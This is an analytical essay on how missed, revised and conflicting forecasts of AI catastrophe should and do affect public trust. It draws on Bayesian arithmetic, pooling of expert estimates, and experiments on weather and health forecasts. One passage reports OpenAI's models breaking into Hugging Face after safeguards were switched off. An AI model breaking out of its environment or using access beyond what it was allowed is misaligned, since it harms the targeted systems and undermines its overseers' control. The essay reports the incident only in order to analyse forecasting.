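People can propose a rule without predicting a disaster, just as they can support a speed limit without expecting every fast driver to crash. Still, campaigners who demand emergency rules for models that soon look weak have misjudged something, and people may reasonably remember it. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* accuses "doomsayers" of constantly moving the goalposts and urges reporters to confront them with their past lobbying. The supporter who asked for examples of failed predictions also accepted that the charge of crying wolf would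 be fair if no AI capable of overpowering humanity appeared within ten years.

The economists were wrong about the dates they predicted for a crash, so a listener who holds those errors against the researchers who fear extinction is blaming the wrong people.

### How far trust should fall

A simple calculation shows how much a missed forecast should count against a forecaster. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a listener thinks a forecaster is equally likely to be calibrated or alarmist. If she is calibrated, the events she warns about happen as often as she predicts. If she is alarmist, they happen 1% of the time, whatever probability she gives.

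She gives an event a 10% chance and it does not happen. A calibrated forecaster would see this result 90% of the time and an alarmist 99% of the time. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence, compares the two:

chance that she is calibrated = (0.5 × 0.90) / (0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.99) = 0.450 / 0.945 ≈ 48%

The listener began at 50%, so the miss has taught him almost nothing. Had she given the event a 90% chance, a calibrated forecaster would have missed only 10% of the time:

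chance that she is calibrated = (0.5 × 0.10) / (0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.99) = 0.050 / 0.545 ≈ 9%

The same method gives the listener's new belief if the event does happen.

| Probability she gave | Belief that she is calibrated if the event does not happen | Belief if it happens |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 48% | 91% |
| 50% | 34% | 98% |
| 90% | 9% | 99% |

It would take about 24 failed forecasts of 10%, each for a separate event, to do as much damage as one failed forecast of 90%. A researcher who repeats the same estimate in 24 interviews has made only one forecast.

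Changing the assumptions alters the exact figures but preserves the contrast. If the alarmist's events never happened, the two results would be 47% and 9%. A listener who began 90% sure that the forecaster was calibrated would still be 89% sure after a failed 10% forecast, but only 48% sure after a failed 90% one.

Roose's observation looks weak by this standard. Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that a forecaster is right to give extinction a 10% chance over ten years, or is an alarmist and the true risk is 1%. If the danger were spread evenly over the decade, one year of survival would lower the reader's belief in the forecaster from 50% to 49.8%. If most of the danger lies in the later years, as Hubinger seems to think, that belief should fall by even less.

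Critics have a better case against confident forecasts with near dates. One example is Amodei's prediction that AI would soon write 90% of code, although it counts more against his judgement of speed than of danger. Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is confident too, but its title is a conditional claim with no date, so nobody can prove it wrong until someone builds superhuman AI. Yudkowsky has repeatedly declined to give dates, so the passage of time can neither damage nor improve his record.

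### Forecasts that people can check

Nobody would survive to check a forecast of extinction that came true, so people can only see such forecasts fail. Even a perfectly calibrated group of extinction forecasters would therefore have an unbroken record of misses in any world where people were still alive to check it.

Forecasts of earlier steps are a fairer test because people can see them come true. Suppose a forecaster names ten separate developments that she thinks would come before a catastrophe, such as an AI system breaking out of a test environment, and gives each a 30% chance by a certain date. If she were an alarmist, each would have only a 5% chance of happening. If three of the ten happen, a listener who began at even odds should be about 96% sure that she is calibrated. If none happen, he should be less than 5% sure. A single missed forecast of extinction should barely change his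 confidence in her.

This only works if people agree beforehand on what would count. After OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, *The Hugging Face Incident* argued that the episode closely matched what earlier warnings had led people to expect. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, whom Ball cites, responded to the talk of rogue AI by saying that OpenAI had switched off the usual safeguards and accidentally left the model a route to the internet. Both descriptions could be accurate. A written forecast would have had to specify whether an escape counted if the developer had accidentally left a route open.

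Correct forecasts of the earlier steps do not prove the final one either. When CNN asked Coxon how AI might cause extinction, he pointed to the hacking incident. Ball reasonably objects that the interviewer should have asked whether that was all he had. Someone who correctly predicted that AI would hack other companies has shown that she understands hacking, but she still needs an argument for how hacking would lead to everyone's death.

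### Whether a wide spread shows ignorance

Ball says Hubinger's figure seems "plucked out of thin air", and Véliz told The Irish Times that predictions are guesses, often wishful ones. But she also thinks the superforecasters are probably closer to the truth than the group who gave 30.5%. If she is right about that, some guesses are better than others, and her word "clueless" is too strong.

Suppose a listener really has no idea which of two forecasters to believe. One gives a catastrophe a 10% chance and the other gives it 0.4%, which are close to Hubinger's figure and the superforecasters' for extinction. (The real forecasts cover different periods, so treating them as answers to the same question is a simplification.) The listener can still combine them. The simplest method is to take the average:

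(10% + 0.4%) / 2 = 5.2%

Another method is to average the odds, meaning the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. The odds for 10% are 0.10 / 0.90 = 0.111, and for 0.4% they are 0.004 / 0.996 = 0.00402. The geometric mean is the square root of the two multiplied together:

√(0.111 × 0.00402) ≈ 0.0211

Converted back into a probability, 0.0211 / 1.0211 is about 2.1%.

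The ordinary average suits someone who thinks one of the two forecasts is right but cannot tell which. The geometric mean treats both as partly right and compares them by ratio, which keeps the higher figure from dominating. Reasonable people could prefer either method, and neither adds any knowledge about AI, but both give answers well above zero. Not knowing the risk is a reason to distrust any precise estimate of it, including a reassuring one.

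Whether this calls for action depends on what the action costs. A precaution is worth taking if its expected benefit is larger than its cost:

probability of the disaster × share of the risk removed × loss if it happens > cost

Suppose the disaster would cost 1,000 units, and a precaution that costs 5 would halve the risk. The precaution is worth buying if the probability of disaster is above 1%, because 1% × 0.5 × 1,000 = 5. Both pooled figures are above that threshold, as is the 10% forecast, but the forecaster who says 0.4% would refuse. If the precaution cost 1 unit, the threshold would fall to 0.2% and even she would accept it. If it cost 40, the threshold would rise to 8% and only the most worried forecaster would still want it. So people who disagree widely about the danger can still agree on cheap precautions, and their disagreement matters most for expensive ones.

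The argument over GPT-2 was partly about the same quantities. Supporters of publishing the model thought the delay harmed research. Chip Huyen, an engineer then at Nvidia, doubted that the staged release removed much risk, because others could easily replicate the work, though she thought it might set a useful precedent. Clark adds a drawback that people often forget. He writes, in the passage that Willison quotes, that governments rarely give power back, so an assessment of a new power should include its effects in the years after the emergency has passed.

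The calculation also needs a finite value for the loss. If extinction counts as infinitely bad, any probability above zero justifies any expense, even against a danger someone has just made up. Estimates of how much of the risk a precaution would remove need evidence too, since a precaution that does nothing is a waste however likely the danger is.

Pooling forecasts can mislead when experts share assumptions. Suppose nine colleagues at one laboratory say 10% and a single outsider says 0.4%. If each person counts equally, the average is 9.0% and the geometric mean of the odds gives 7.4%. But if all nine rely on the same argument about how AI will improve itself, their estimates should count as one, which gives the original 5.2% and 2.1%. Shared assumptions can mislead even in a large group. If the errors of 100 experts have a correlation of 0.5 with one another, their average is only about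 as reliable as that of two independent experts.

This applies to reassuring figures too. Superforecasters may all rely on the failure of past predictions of doom, which is sensible until something new happens. Safety researchers often chose their career because they were already worried. Agreement among "hundreds of experts" that AI will or won't cause catastrophe is weaker evidence than it sounds if they all learned the same argument from the same books.

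### Warnings as advertising

Critics who call the warnings marketing mean different things by it. Jones accuses the executives of "self-promotion masquerading as self-criticism", which is an accusation of dishonesty. Ball accepts that Coxon and Hubinger are sincere and says only that alarm can become a kind of salesmanship, since a technology that could wipe out civilisation must be very powerful. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, similarly thinks that the warnings help to sell AI whether or not anyone intends it, and that the risks can still be real. He notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both hope to float on the stock market at around a trillion dollars, and that AI capable of ending civilisation can presumably also do routine work such as answering emails.

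Nobody has shown that the warnings bring in money. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) consider the claim that talk of extinction increases hype and investment. They accept that funding for generative AI nearly octupled after 2022, to $25.2 billion, but say there is "no evidence" that the warnings caused the increase. They think it more likely that ChatGPT both attracted the investors and frightened the researchers. Uuk has an interest in the answer because he works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 pause letter, but the argument is sound regardless of who makes it. The same argument applies to Marcus's remark that Anthropic's valuation leapt after the Mythos announcement, since a model that finds flaws in every major operating system would probably impress investors even if its maker never called it dangerous.

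This reply addresses the effect of the warnings but not the motive, since a company might exaggerate to attract investors and still attract none. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, makes the accusation about motive in Hindustan Times' *‘Primarily a PR story’*. He sees OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face break-in as part of a publicity campaign, begun with GPT-2, in which OpenAI warns of danger and implies that it deserves large investments and a privileged place in regulation. Even if he is right about the publicity, the break-in was real. Thickstun himself says that language models are getting quite good at finding security flaws, and Hugging Face had disclosed the attack five days before OpenAI described its part in it.

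A good forecasting record would not prove that a company is honest. An executive might publish a warning to impress investors while believing it is exaggerated, and the warning might prove correct by luck. But a sales motive does affect how much a listener can learn from the warning.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a company would issue a warning 80% of the time if its product were dangerous and 60% of the time if it were not, because warnings are good publicity. A listener who initially thought danger and safety equally likely should be about 57% sure of the danger after hearing the warning. If the warning came instead from an academic with nothing to sell, who would give it 80% of the time if the danger were real and 10% if it were not, the same listener should be about 89% sure. The sales motive makes the company's warning weaker evidence of danger, but not evidence of safety.

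What people give up is better evidence of their honesty. Hinton and Coxon gave up their jobs. Anthropic gave up about two months of general sales of Mythos and committed up to $100 million in free usage to the organisations that had access, although it planned to charge them once that ran out. Jones thinks openness would be a better sign, and complains that the companies warning about AI keep their training data secret. Freethink's writer advises reporters to ask who pays for a warning, and notes that the Future of Life Institute received a cryptocurrency donation worth over half a billion dollars in 2021. Sceptics can have something to sell too. Véliz has recently published a book about the dangers of prediction, and Freethink's writer was about to publish one on the panic over AI.

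## Laboratory experiments on changing forecasts and false alarms

Bayes' theorem gives the amount by which a missed forecast should reduce trust. Psychologists have often used weather forecasts to measure how much trust people actually lose. An experimenter can change a snow forecast from four inches to six, keep everything else the same, and reveal a minute later how much snow fell.

In October 2016, weather forecasters warned western Washington State of historic winds on the coming Saturday. By late Friday an extreme storm looked less likely, but they did not immediately downgrade the public forecast because they wanted to protect public trust. Saturday was merely windy, and critics called the warning a gross exaggeration, so the delay may have damaged that trust. Burgeno and Joslyn (2020), in *The Impact of Weather Forecast Inconsistency on User Trust*, tested whether people mind a changed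 forecast more than a wrong one.

### When a forecaster changes the forecast

Psychology students at the University of Washington took part in three experiments. The first used answers from 363 students, who each advised schools on snow closures over 24 imaginary weeks, with four steps in each week.

1. On Monday, the student read a forecast of Wednesday's snowfall, estimated how much would fall, and rated trust in the forecast on a six-point scale from "not at all" to "completely".
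2. On Tuesday, the student read a second forecast from the same provider, which either repeated Monday's figure or changed it, and answered the same questions.
3. On Tuesday night, the student advised the school to close or stay open. The rule was to close for six inches or more. Closing cost 2 points from a budget of 120, and staying open in heavy snow cost 6.
4. On Wednesday, the student learned how much snow had fallen and rated trust in that week's forecasts again.

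Apart from some filler weeks that disguised the pattern, half of Tuesday's forecasts were exactly right. The other half were off by two inches, which was always enough to make the wrong advice look correct.

After learning the outcome, students gave consistent forecasts an average trust rating of 3.21 and changed forecasts 3.07. Accurate forecasts averaged 3.35 and inaccurate ones 2.93. Burgeno and Joslyn report a Cohen's d of 0.24 for changing the forecast and 0.79 for an inaccurate forecast. The usual formula, applied to their averages and standard deviations, gives smaller values, about 0.16 and 0.48. By either method, an error reduced trust roughly three times as much as a change did.

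The size of each effect also depended on the other. When Tuesday's forecast was right, changing the forecast lowered trust from 3.45 to 3.25. When it was wrong, the change lowered trust only from 2.96 to 2.90, a difference that could easily be chance. A forecaster who sticks to an old forecast to look steady therefore gains little trust if it turns out to be wrong.

But the first experiment's comparison of errors and changes was not quite fair. Every error crossed the six-inch threshold for closing a school, while only half the changes did, and some changes were smaller than the errors. In the second experiment, all the changes were two inches, and in the third, they also all crossed the threshold.

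| Experiment | Students | Trust lost if the forecast changed | Trust lost if it was wrong | Trust if changed but right | Trust if unchanged but wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 363 | 0.14 | 0.42 | 3.25 | 2.96 |
| 2 | 162 | 0.20 | 0.39 | 3.29 | 3.10 |
| 3 | 158 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 3.21 | 3.11 |

Errors lowered trust more than changes did in every experiment, but the gap was much narrower in the third, where the published effect sizes were 0.61 for a change and 0.79 for an error. The difference in the last two columns also shrank enough that it could have been due to chance. People seem to mind a revision more when it reverses what they should do. The third experiment may slightly understate the effect of errors, though, because in half of the inaccurate weeks the forecaster had been right on Monday and then changed the forecast, and students may have given some credit for the first one.

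Changing a forecast may lower ratings partly because it means that one of the forecasts was wrong. If a forecaster says four inches on Monday and six on Tuesday, and six inches fall, Monday's forecast was wrong, while a forecaster who said six both times was right twice. Error cannot explain, however, why students also gave lower ratings before they knew the outcome. Burgeno and Joslyn describe this earlier effect as smaller, but they seem to have calculated its effect size (d) differently. Before the outcome, changing the forecast lowered ratings by 0.14, 0.19 and 0.32 points on the scale, almost the same as afterwards.

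Students still used the revised forecasts. Each extra inch in Tuesday's forecast raised their own estimates by about 0.8 inches, while an extra inch in Monday's raised them by at most 0.13. They treated the newer forecast as a replacement, but a change also made them expect a wider range of outcomes. In the second experiment, this uncertainty mostly made them more careful. When the final forecast was a safe four inches, they closed 23% of schools if the forecast had changed and 9% if it had not. When the final forecast was seven inches, a change lowered closures slightly, from 95% to 91%.

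Distrust did not build up over time either. Each fictitious provider was either always consistent or always inconsistent for six weeks in a row, so students had time to form an opinion of it. Trust clearly drifted in only one of 24 such runs. Burgeno and Joslyn suggest that a change lowered students' trust in the forecast rather than in the provider. That is encouraging for experts who revise their views, but the providers were only names on a screen, and students rated the forecasts rather than the people behind them.

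### When forecasters disagree

Su, Burgeno and Joslyn (2021), in *The Effects of Consistency among Simultaneous Forecasts on Weather-Related Decisions*, adapted the task to test disagreement between sources. They showed 349 students, side by side, two providers' forecasts that were either identical or differed by two inches. The students rated each forecast before and after learning the outcome. The researchers analysed the ratings for only one provider and did not tell the students which.

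Before students knew the outcome, their trust in that provider's forecast averaged 3.11 when the other provider agreed and 2.95 when it disagreed. Once they could see whether the forecast had been right, disagreement no longer had a clear overall effect, but accuracy had a large one. Students rated accurate forecasts 3.51 and inaccurate ones 2.40.

When the provider was wrong, students trusted its forecast more if the other provider had contradicted it (2.49) than if both had made the same mistake (2.31). This went against the researchers' expectations. The contradicting forecast was correct in every one of those cases, which might have made the error more obvious. Su and colleagues suggest that the disagreement had led students to expect surprises, so an error seemed less bad.

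Disagreement also reduced students' confidence in their own decisions, from 3.27 to 2.93, about twice the drop in their trust in the forecast. They expected a wider range of snowfall, 3.18 inches from lowest to highest instead of 2.71, and took more precautions, closing 63% of schools instead of 57%. Their own estimates fell close to the average of the two forecasts but leaned slightly towards the higher one, so they still used both.

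This is some evidence against the idea that contradictory expert forecasts make people ignore a danger. But closing a school had a small downside compared with leaving it open in heavy snow, and the students in the experiment knew this. If the precaution had had a large downside, they might have responded to the same doubt by doing nothing.

### False alarms

Burgeno and Joslyn divided the forecast errors equally between false alarms, when the forecaster predicted heavy snow that did not come, and misses, when heavy snow fell after a forecast of less snow. They did not report trust separately for the two. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) varied how many false alarms people experienced. Participants read a forecast of the overnight low temperature, received advice from a decision aid, and chose whether to salt a town's roads or risk ice.

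The study of 354 participants found a cry-wolf effect, in which more false alarms made people less willing to take precautions. InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* quotes the researchers' claim that this was the first evidence of the effect on weather decisions from a controlled experiment. They judged the effect moderate, so over-warning does real harm but does not destroy belief entirely, as it does in the fable.

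Even a good adviser will raise some false alarms. In the school task, closing loses 2 points and staying open in heavy snow loses 6, so closing is the better choice whenever the chance of heavy snow is above one in three. An adviser who recommended closing whenever the chance was 40% would be right, although 60% of those closures would prove unnecessary. If staying open in heavy snow lost 60 points, the threshold would fall to one in thirty. Closing at a 5% chance would then be right, although 95 in 100 closures would prove unnecessary. The worse the disaster is compared with the precaution, the more false alarms a competent adviser will raise. A high rate of false alarms therefore does not by itself prove that an adviser is exaggerating, even if it makes people stop listening.

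People can also ignore a warning without distrusting whoever gave it. LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, cites evidence that people judge a rare event less likely when they have lived through many occasions on which it might have happened than when they have only read its probability. False alarms supply that experience. He also points out that people tend to risk a large loss rather than accept a small certain one, which may be why some refuse to evacuate. When Hurricane Ike approached the American Gulf Coast in 2008, 40% of residents defied mandatory evacuation orders, although officials had warned of "certain death". A study that measured only whether people obeyed could mistake this risk-taking for a cry-wolf effect.

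### Whether stating a probability protects trust

LeClerc and Joslyn also gave some participants the probability of freezing. *The Impact of Forecast Inconsistency and Probabilistic Forecasts on Users’ Trust* (Burgeno and Joslyn, 2023) summarises the finding that stating a probability preserved trust better than reducing false alarms did and made people more likely to follow the warnings. The obvious explanation is that a forecaster who gave a 40% chance of ice was not clearly wrong if the roads stay dry.

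Burgeno and Joslyn then tested whether probabilities also protect trust when a forecast changes. They reused the school-closure task, replacing its invented figures with lightly edited forecasts for a snowstorm that hit the eastern United States in February 2017. They analysed answers from 398 students, who each made 130 decisions. Half the students saw only a predicted snow depth, while the other half also saw the chance of six inches or more, which the researchers had adjusted to match how often that much snow fell.

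Average trust was 3.99 among students who saw probabilities and 3.82 among those who did not, a small difference (d ≈ 0.12). Errors also reduced trust less when students saw probabilities. Each extra inch of error raised the odds of a lower trust rating by 17% among students who saw only a depth, and by 13% among those who also saw a probability. Students who saw probabilities also made better decisions, closing more schools when the risk justified it and fewer when it did not.

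Changes in the forecast slightly increased trust, although the researchers had expected them to reduce it, as before, and had expected probabilities to limit the damage. Each extra inch between the two forecasts lowered the odds of a lower trust rating by about 7%. One possible reason is that students took a change as an honest sign of uncertainty. Another is specific to that storm. Most of the changes were upward, and in 72% of those cases even more snow fell than the second forecast predicted, so students kept seeing the trend confirmed. Fewer changes crossed the six-inch line, too. The experiment is therefore evidence against the claim that revising a forecast always damages trust, though it doesn't establish that revision increases trust.

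Probabilities may need to be reliable to protect trust in a forecaster. In the first of the 2020 experiments, half the students saw chances of heavy snow between 30% and 60%, but heavy snow fell half the time regardless of the forecast. Those probabilities had no detectable effect on trust. Since nobody can check whether a p(doom) is calibrated, giving one may not protect trust in a safety researcher the way a chance of snow protects trust in a weather forecaster.

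However, giving a number can help even after a single event. Jenkins, Harris and Lark, in *When Unlikely Outcomes Occur*, asked 291 people recruited online to read about an erupting volcano. Some read a volcanologist's forecast that lava was "unlikely" to reach 3.5 kilometres, others read that there was a "20% likelihood", and two further groups read both expressions, in opposite orders. Participants then learned that the lava had flowed further than 3.5 kilometres. Before and after learning this, they rated how knowledgeable the expert seemed and how much they trusted the information, and the researchers averaged the two ratings into a credibility score.

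Credibility fell in every group, most for "unlikely" and least for the number alone. The phrase "unlikely (20% likelihood)" also did significantly worse than the number alone, so adding a number in brackets did not undo the effect of the word. In earlier experiments, people completing a sentence about how far a flood was "unlikely" to extend tended to choose a distance greater than any on the chart in front of them. They seem to hear "unlikely" as "this won't happen", which may explain why they feel misled when it does. In two further experiments, Jenkins and colleagues found that a range of probabilities protected credibility as well as a single figure did.

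If the volcanologist made a mistake, it was sounding too reassuring, so the experiment bears more on experts who call an AI catastrophe unlikely than on those who warn of one. A false alarm is the reverse, when an expert calls something likely and it does not happen. Jenkins and Harris (2018), in *Maintaining credibility when communicating uncertainty*, note that the choice between words and numbers has no consistent effect on forecasts of high probability.

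When experts don't give a probability, people are also left to guess one. Issues in Science and Technology's *Communicating Uncertainty* gives the example of health officials who warn of a pandemic that never comes. If the officials seemed to imply a 70% chance, they will look alarmist, even if they privately thought the chance was 10%.

### From snow to AI

The students learned within minutes whether a forecast was right, and then tried again, 24 times or more. Someone who hears that AI may kill everyone within ten years has to react without knowing the outcome. The best guide to that person's reaction is how students felt before they learned the outcome, when a changed or disputed forecast lowered trust by only 0.14 to 0.32 of a point on a six-point scale. Accuracy had the largest effect on trust in every comparison except one set of naturalistic revisions, where the units differ. Because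 the AI audience cannot yet observe accuracy and has little else to go on, contradictions may affect its trust more.

The contradictions were also mild. In the tightly controlled experiments, forecasts differed by about two inches, and Burgeno and Joslyn say that larger gaps might produce a different pattern. In the 2023 experiment, gaps of up to eight inches didn't harm trust, but even that disagreement is modest compared with the one between Yampolskiy and LeCun. Su and colleagues used only two sources and warn that adding more could change the result. Every forecaster in these experiments predicted snow, in the same units, so no participant heard forecasts of opposed catastrophes.

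Students also had years of experience with weather forecasts, which usually improve as the day approaches, so they had good reason to treat a revision as better information. People have no such experience with forecasts of superintelligence. When the *AI 2027* forecast moved later and then earlier again, readers could not tell from past cases whether the newest date was likely to be the best.

Participants in these experiments had little at stake, and their decisions were not political. In Su and colleagues' experiment, a student with perfect foresight would have earned about $6, and only around 30% of students won any bonus. Closing an imaginary school does not hurt a company or offend a political party, but rules for AI burden people who can argue back and who have a reason to call an uncertain warning false. A laboratory session also cannot show how long distrust lasts, though records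 of real tornado warnings might. Burgeno and Joslyn do cite an earlier experiment in which distrust persisted long after the forecasts had improved.

Burgeno and Joslyn distinguish "calculative" trust, which rests on past performance and the quality of a forecast, from "relational" trust, which rests on the forecaster's intentions. They measured calculative trust, which is mostly a judgement of competence. The students had no reason to suspect that TruWeather, one of the invented providers, had a financial motive for predicting snow, so the results may not apply to people who distrust an AI company's motives.

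Burgeno and Joslyn also suggest that people may tolerate conflicting forecasts better than conflicting advice, which could matter a good deal for AI policy. They cite a study of African Americans who stayed in New Orleans during Hurricane Katrina, which found that contradictory evacuation orders made the storm seem less serious and contributed to decisions not to leave. The students, however, saw only conflicting snowfall forecasts and had a clear rule for what to do at a given depth. The public debate about AI has no such rule, and experts disagree about both how dangerous the technology is and whether to slow it down.

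## Experiments on conflicting health and science claims

Research on health and contested science adds two influences missing from the weather experiments, where the snow forecasts had no political supporters or opponents and students read them without a journalist in between. Much of this research dates from the COVID-19 pandemic, when scientists had to revise their forecasts in public. Dyer, in *Covid-19*, reported that the model most cited by the White House first put American deaths at about 90,000, then at 60,000, and then at about 134,000 by early August 2020. The last revision was made partly because many states were lifting their lockdowns and people were moving around more. Anyone who saw only the three totals could easily have concluded that the modellers were guessing.

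### Support now and trust later

*Model uncertainty, political contestation, and public trust in science* (2020), by Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner of Cornell University, reports five survey experiments conducted in May and June 2020 with more than 6,000 American adults. Respondents read short texts about models of the COVID-19 pandemic, then answered questions about using such models to decide on lockdowns and reopening, and about their support for science in general.

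Some of the texts ignored the uncertainty in the models and emphasized the most alarming projections. Cornell's announcement of the study, *Sensational COVID-19 communication erodes confidence in science* (2020), gives as an example of this style an article in The Atlantic that called Georgia's reopening an "experiment in human sacrifice". The alarming texts raised support for using the models by 21%, mostly among people who knew less about science. Cornell gives no starting level, so the figure may mean percentage points. Texts that acknowledged uncertainty were less persuasive (Dolan, 2020, *Democratic criticism of COVID-19 models — but not Republican criticism — erodes public trust*).

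Kreps and Kriner also tested what happened when the projections changed, and concluded that reversals "may temper these effects or even reduce scientific trust". This finding is more tentative than the 21% gain, although the title of Cornell's announcement makes the loss of confidence sound like the main result.

Kriner described the trade-off to Dolan: a message that hides uncertainty and stresses catastrophe can rally support at first but do harm later, when new data contradict it. The benefit and the harm may also fall on different people. A campaigner who wants a bill passed this year benefits from the early support, and the law stays in force even if the forecast later changes. The later harm falls on the scientist who has to issue the next warning. Campaigners and research institutes that agree about the danger of AI could therefore have good reasons to disagree about how confidently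 to describe it.

A confident message does not always win more support, even at first. In *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, Batteux and colleagues (2022) gave 328 people an announcement about a COVID-19 vaccine that either expressed certainty or acknowledged uncertainty. Everyone then read conflicting information. After the announcement alone, the two groups were almost equally willing to get vaccinated (d = 0.01). After the conflicting information, willingness fell in both groups, but it fell more among people who had read the certain version, who ended up slightly less willing than the others (d = 0.20). Chance could just about explain this final gap, but it is unlikely to explain the difference between the two declines. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* found a similar pattern for trust. People trusted a government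 representative less after evidence suggested that a vaccine worked less well than the representative had said, but their trust fell less if the first message had been uncertain.

In that experiment, expressing certainty had no benefit at first and did some harm later. One explanation for the difference from Kreps and Kriner's result is that their alarming texts were vivid as well as confident, and the vividness may account for most of the effect. Their texts also raised an alarm, while the messages in the other experiment offered a remedy. If vividness persuades people, someone who warns about AI could describe the danger in detail, admit that the odds are unknown, and still keep much of the support.

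### The speaker's party

Kreps and Kriner also varied who criticised the models. Some respondents read that "some Democratic Governors have questioned the accuracy" of the models, while others read the same about Republican governors. Criticism attributed to Democratic governors reduced support for science. Criticism attributed to Republican governors had little effect overall, but among Democratic respondents it seemed to increase support for science and for using the models.

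Real quotations produced similar results. A disparaging remark about the models by Andrew Cuomo, the Democratic governor of New York, reduced support for using them by 13% and also reduced support for science. A quotation from John Cornyn, a Republican senator from Texas, did not have a comparable negative effect.

Kriner's explanation is that people already expected Republicans to criticise the models, so they learned nothing new from it. Democrats who criticised the models were going against their party, which made the criticism seem less partisan. This is plausible but doesn't fit all the results, because Republican governors who supported the models were also going against their party's mainstream, and their support had no clear effect either. According to Lab Manager, Kreps and Kriner suggest that the Republican party's messages about the science were too mixed for any one of them to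 stand out. The two explanations are hard to reconcile, because if the party's messages were that mixed, people had less reason to expect criticism from it.

If surprise does matter, the critics who can most damage warnings about AI are those whom people expect to support them. Readers who know Gary Marcus's views will learn little when he calls the risk of extinction overblown, but they would learn more if Evan Hubinger said it. The result about parties applies to AI only if voters expect one party to defend AI researchers and the other to attack them. These expectations can change quickly. Kriner thought that COVID-19 science might have become more politicised in the few months since he collected his data.

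### When official advice changes

*A brief forewarning intervention overcomes negative effects of salient changes* (Gretton, Meyers and colleagues, 2021) examined advice, which requires more of people than the projections Kreps and Kriner studied. Its first experiment, in October 2020, had 300 participants in Canada and the United States. Everyone read four short passages about the pandemic, in one of two versions. In the consistent version of the mask passage, officials had recommended masks months earlier and still did. In the other version, they had advised against masks and now recommended them. The other three passages, on distancing, children, and infection without symptoms, followed the same pattern.

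Reading about changes lowered participants' ratings of the scientists' expertise by 0.44 points on a seven-point scale and of their trustworthiness by 0.36. Ratings of public health authorities fell by similar amounts, though the fall in their trustworthiness could have been due to chance. The effect on what people planned to do was less consistent. Canadians became less willing to download a contact-tracing app (an average of 2.41 out of 5 instead of 3.16), but Americans did not. Willingness to get vaccinated hardly changed, perhaps because more than 80% of participants already intended to.

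The second experiment tested a remedy on 1,399 Americans. Before the passages, some of them read a 98-word explanation that scientific knowledge evolves and improves, so officials who consistently follow the best evidence will sometimes have to change their advice.

| What participants read | Expertise of authorities (out of 7) | Trustworthiness of authorities (out of 7) | Intention to get vaccinated (out of 5) |
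|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation, consistent advice | 5.30 | 5.17 | 3.81 |
| No explanation, changed advice | 4.91 | 4.80 | 3.62 |
| Explanation, consistent advice | 5.01 | 4.98 | 3.79 |
| Explanation, changed advice | 5.09 | 5.08 | 3.87 |

Without the explanation, changed advice lowered trustworthiness ratings by 0.37 points (d ≈ 0.24) and expertise ratings by slightly more. With the explanation, changed advice made no clear difference to either rating. But the explanation also lowered the expertise ratings of authorities whose advice had stayed the same. It seems to have made people care less about consistency.

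An AI forecaster could easily give such an explanation in advance, and it would be honest if new evidence does drive the revisions. But it would protect a bad forecaster just as well, because it doesn't show that the newer forecast is better than the old one. In Gretton and colleagues' experiment, the explanation came from the researchers, and they suspect that people might dismiss it as an excuse if it came from the official who was changing the advice.

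Two features of the design limit how far the results apply to AI. Nobody read a neutral version, so reminders of change may have lowered trust, or reminders of consistency may have raised it. Also, officials moved towards greater caution in every passage that reported a change, whereas AI forecasters who postpone a catastrophe move towards less. Gretton and colleagues do not know whether that would damage trust as much. The public might forgive experts for having been careful too early, or might conclude that the first alarm was false.

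### Carry-over to later messages

Distrust is more worrying when it spreads from the expert who was wrong to others who could still warn people. Gretton and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Rafkin and others in which some participants read statements by Donald Trump that first played down the coronavirus and then acknowledged the risk. Others read neutral statements before the same acknowledgement. Those who saw the inconsistency thought the government less credible. They also changed their own estimates of the death toll less when they saw projections from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, which had not made Trump's statements. Inconsistency may not have been the cause, because participants may simply have disliked hearing the danger played down.

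*Effects of Prior Exposure to Conflicting Health Information* (Nagler, Vogel and colleagues, 2021) reports the experiment that comes closest to testing for lasting damage. In the summer of 2020, Nagler and colleagues surveyed 2,716 American adults three times. In the first two surveys, participants read news stories and social media posts about six subjects, including breast cancer screening, vitamin D, alcohol and carbohydrates. Nagler and colleagues randomly assigned each participant to stories with or without conflict over the evidence or advice, and the two sets were otherwise the same.

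The third survey came at least a week after the second reading, according to the University of Minnesota's *Prior exposure to conflicting health information reduces people's receptivity to messages* (2021). This time participants saw advertisements from real health campaigns for fruit and vegetables, exercise, and colorectal cancer screening. All three have broad scientific support, and none had been a subject of the earlier stories. MedPath's *Effects of Prior Exposure to Conflicting Health Information* reproduces the trial's registration, which lists the questions that followed. Participants rated, for instance, whether the claims were exaggerated, whether the advertisement was meant to manipulate them, and how confident they were that evidence supported it.

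People who had read about conflicting claims resisted the advertisements more and viewed the promoted behaviour less favourably. Nagler and colleagues attributed most of this effect to "backlash", a general irritation with health advice and research. Because the stories were randomly assigned, there is strong evidence that reading about conflict caused the effect. The evidence that backlash was the reason is weaker, since the researchers measured people's irritation but could not assign it.

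In a sample this size, a simple comparison of two equal groups would reliably detect a d of about 0.11, roughly half of what researchers conventionally call small, so the effect could be real but small. The result is good evidence of carry-over from two readings, but it gives little reason to think that those readings alone would make anyone ignore a serious warning. Repeated exposure might do more, and it is common. *Conflictive Uncertainty* cites a survey in which 72% of American adults reported medium or high exposure to conflicting information about nutrition. Both groups had probably met a good deal of conflicting information before the experiment, so the experiment measured the effect of adding more.

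In *Cascade of confusion*, Jesch (2023) studied whether confusion and backlash change what people intend to do, and got inconsistent results. In an experiment with 700 people, those who read conflicting health messages reported more confusion, backlash and negative feelings than those who read neutral ones, but were only marginally less willing to follow new health recommendations. In a separate survey of 700 people, those who recalled more conflicting information were, on one measure, more willing to follow health advice. This could be because people who follow health news closely probably see more contradictions and also take more care of themselves, though that would not explain the experiment's results.

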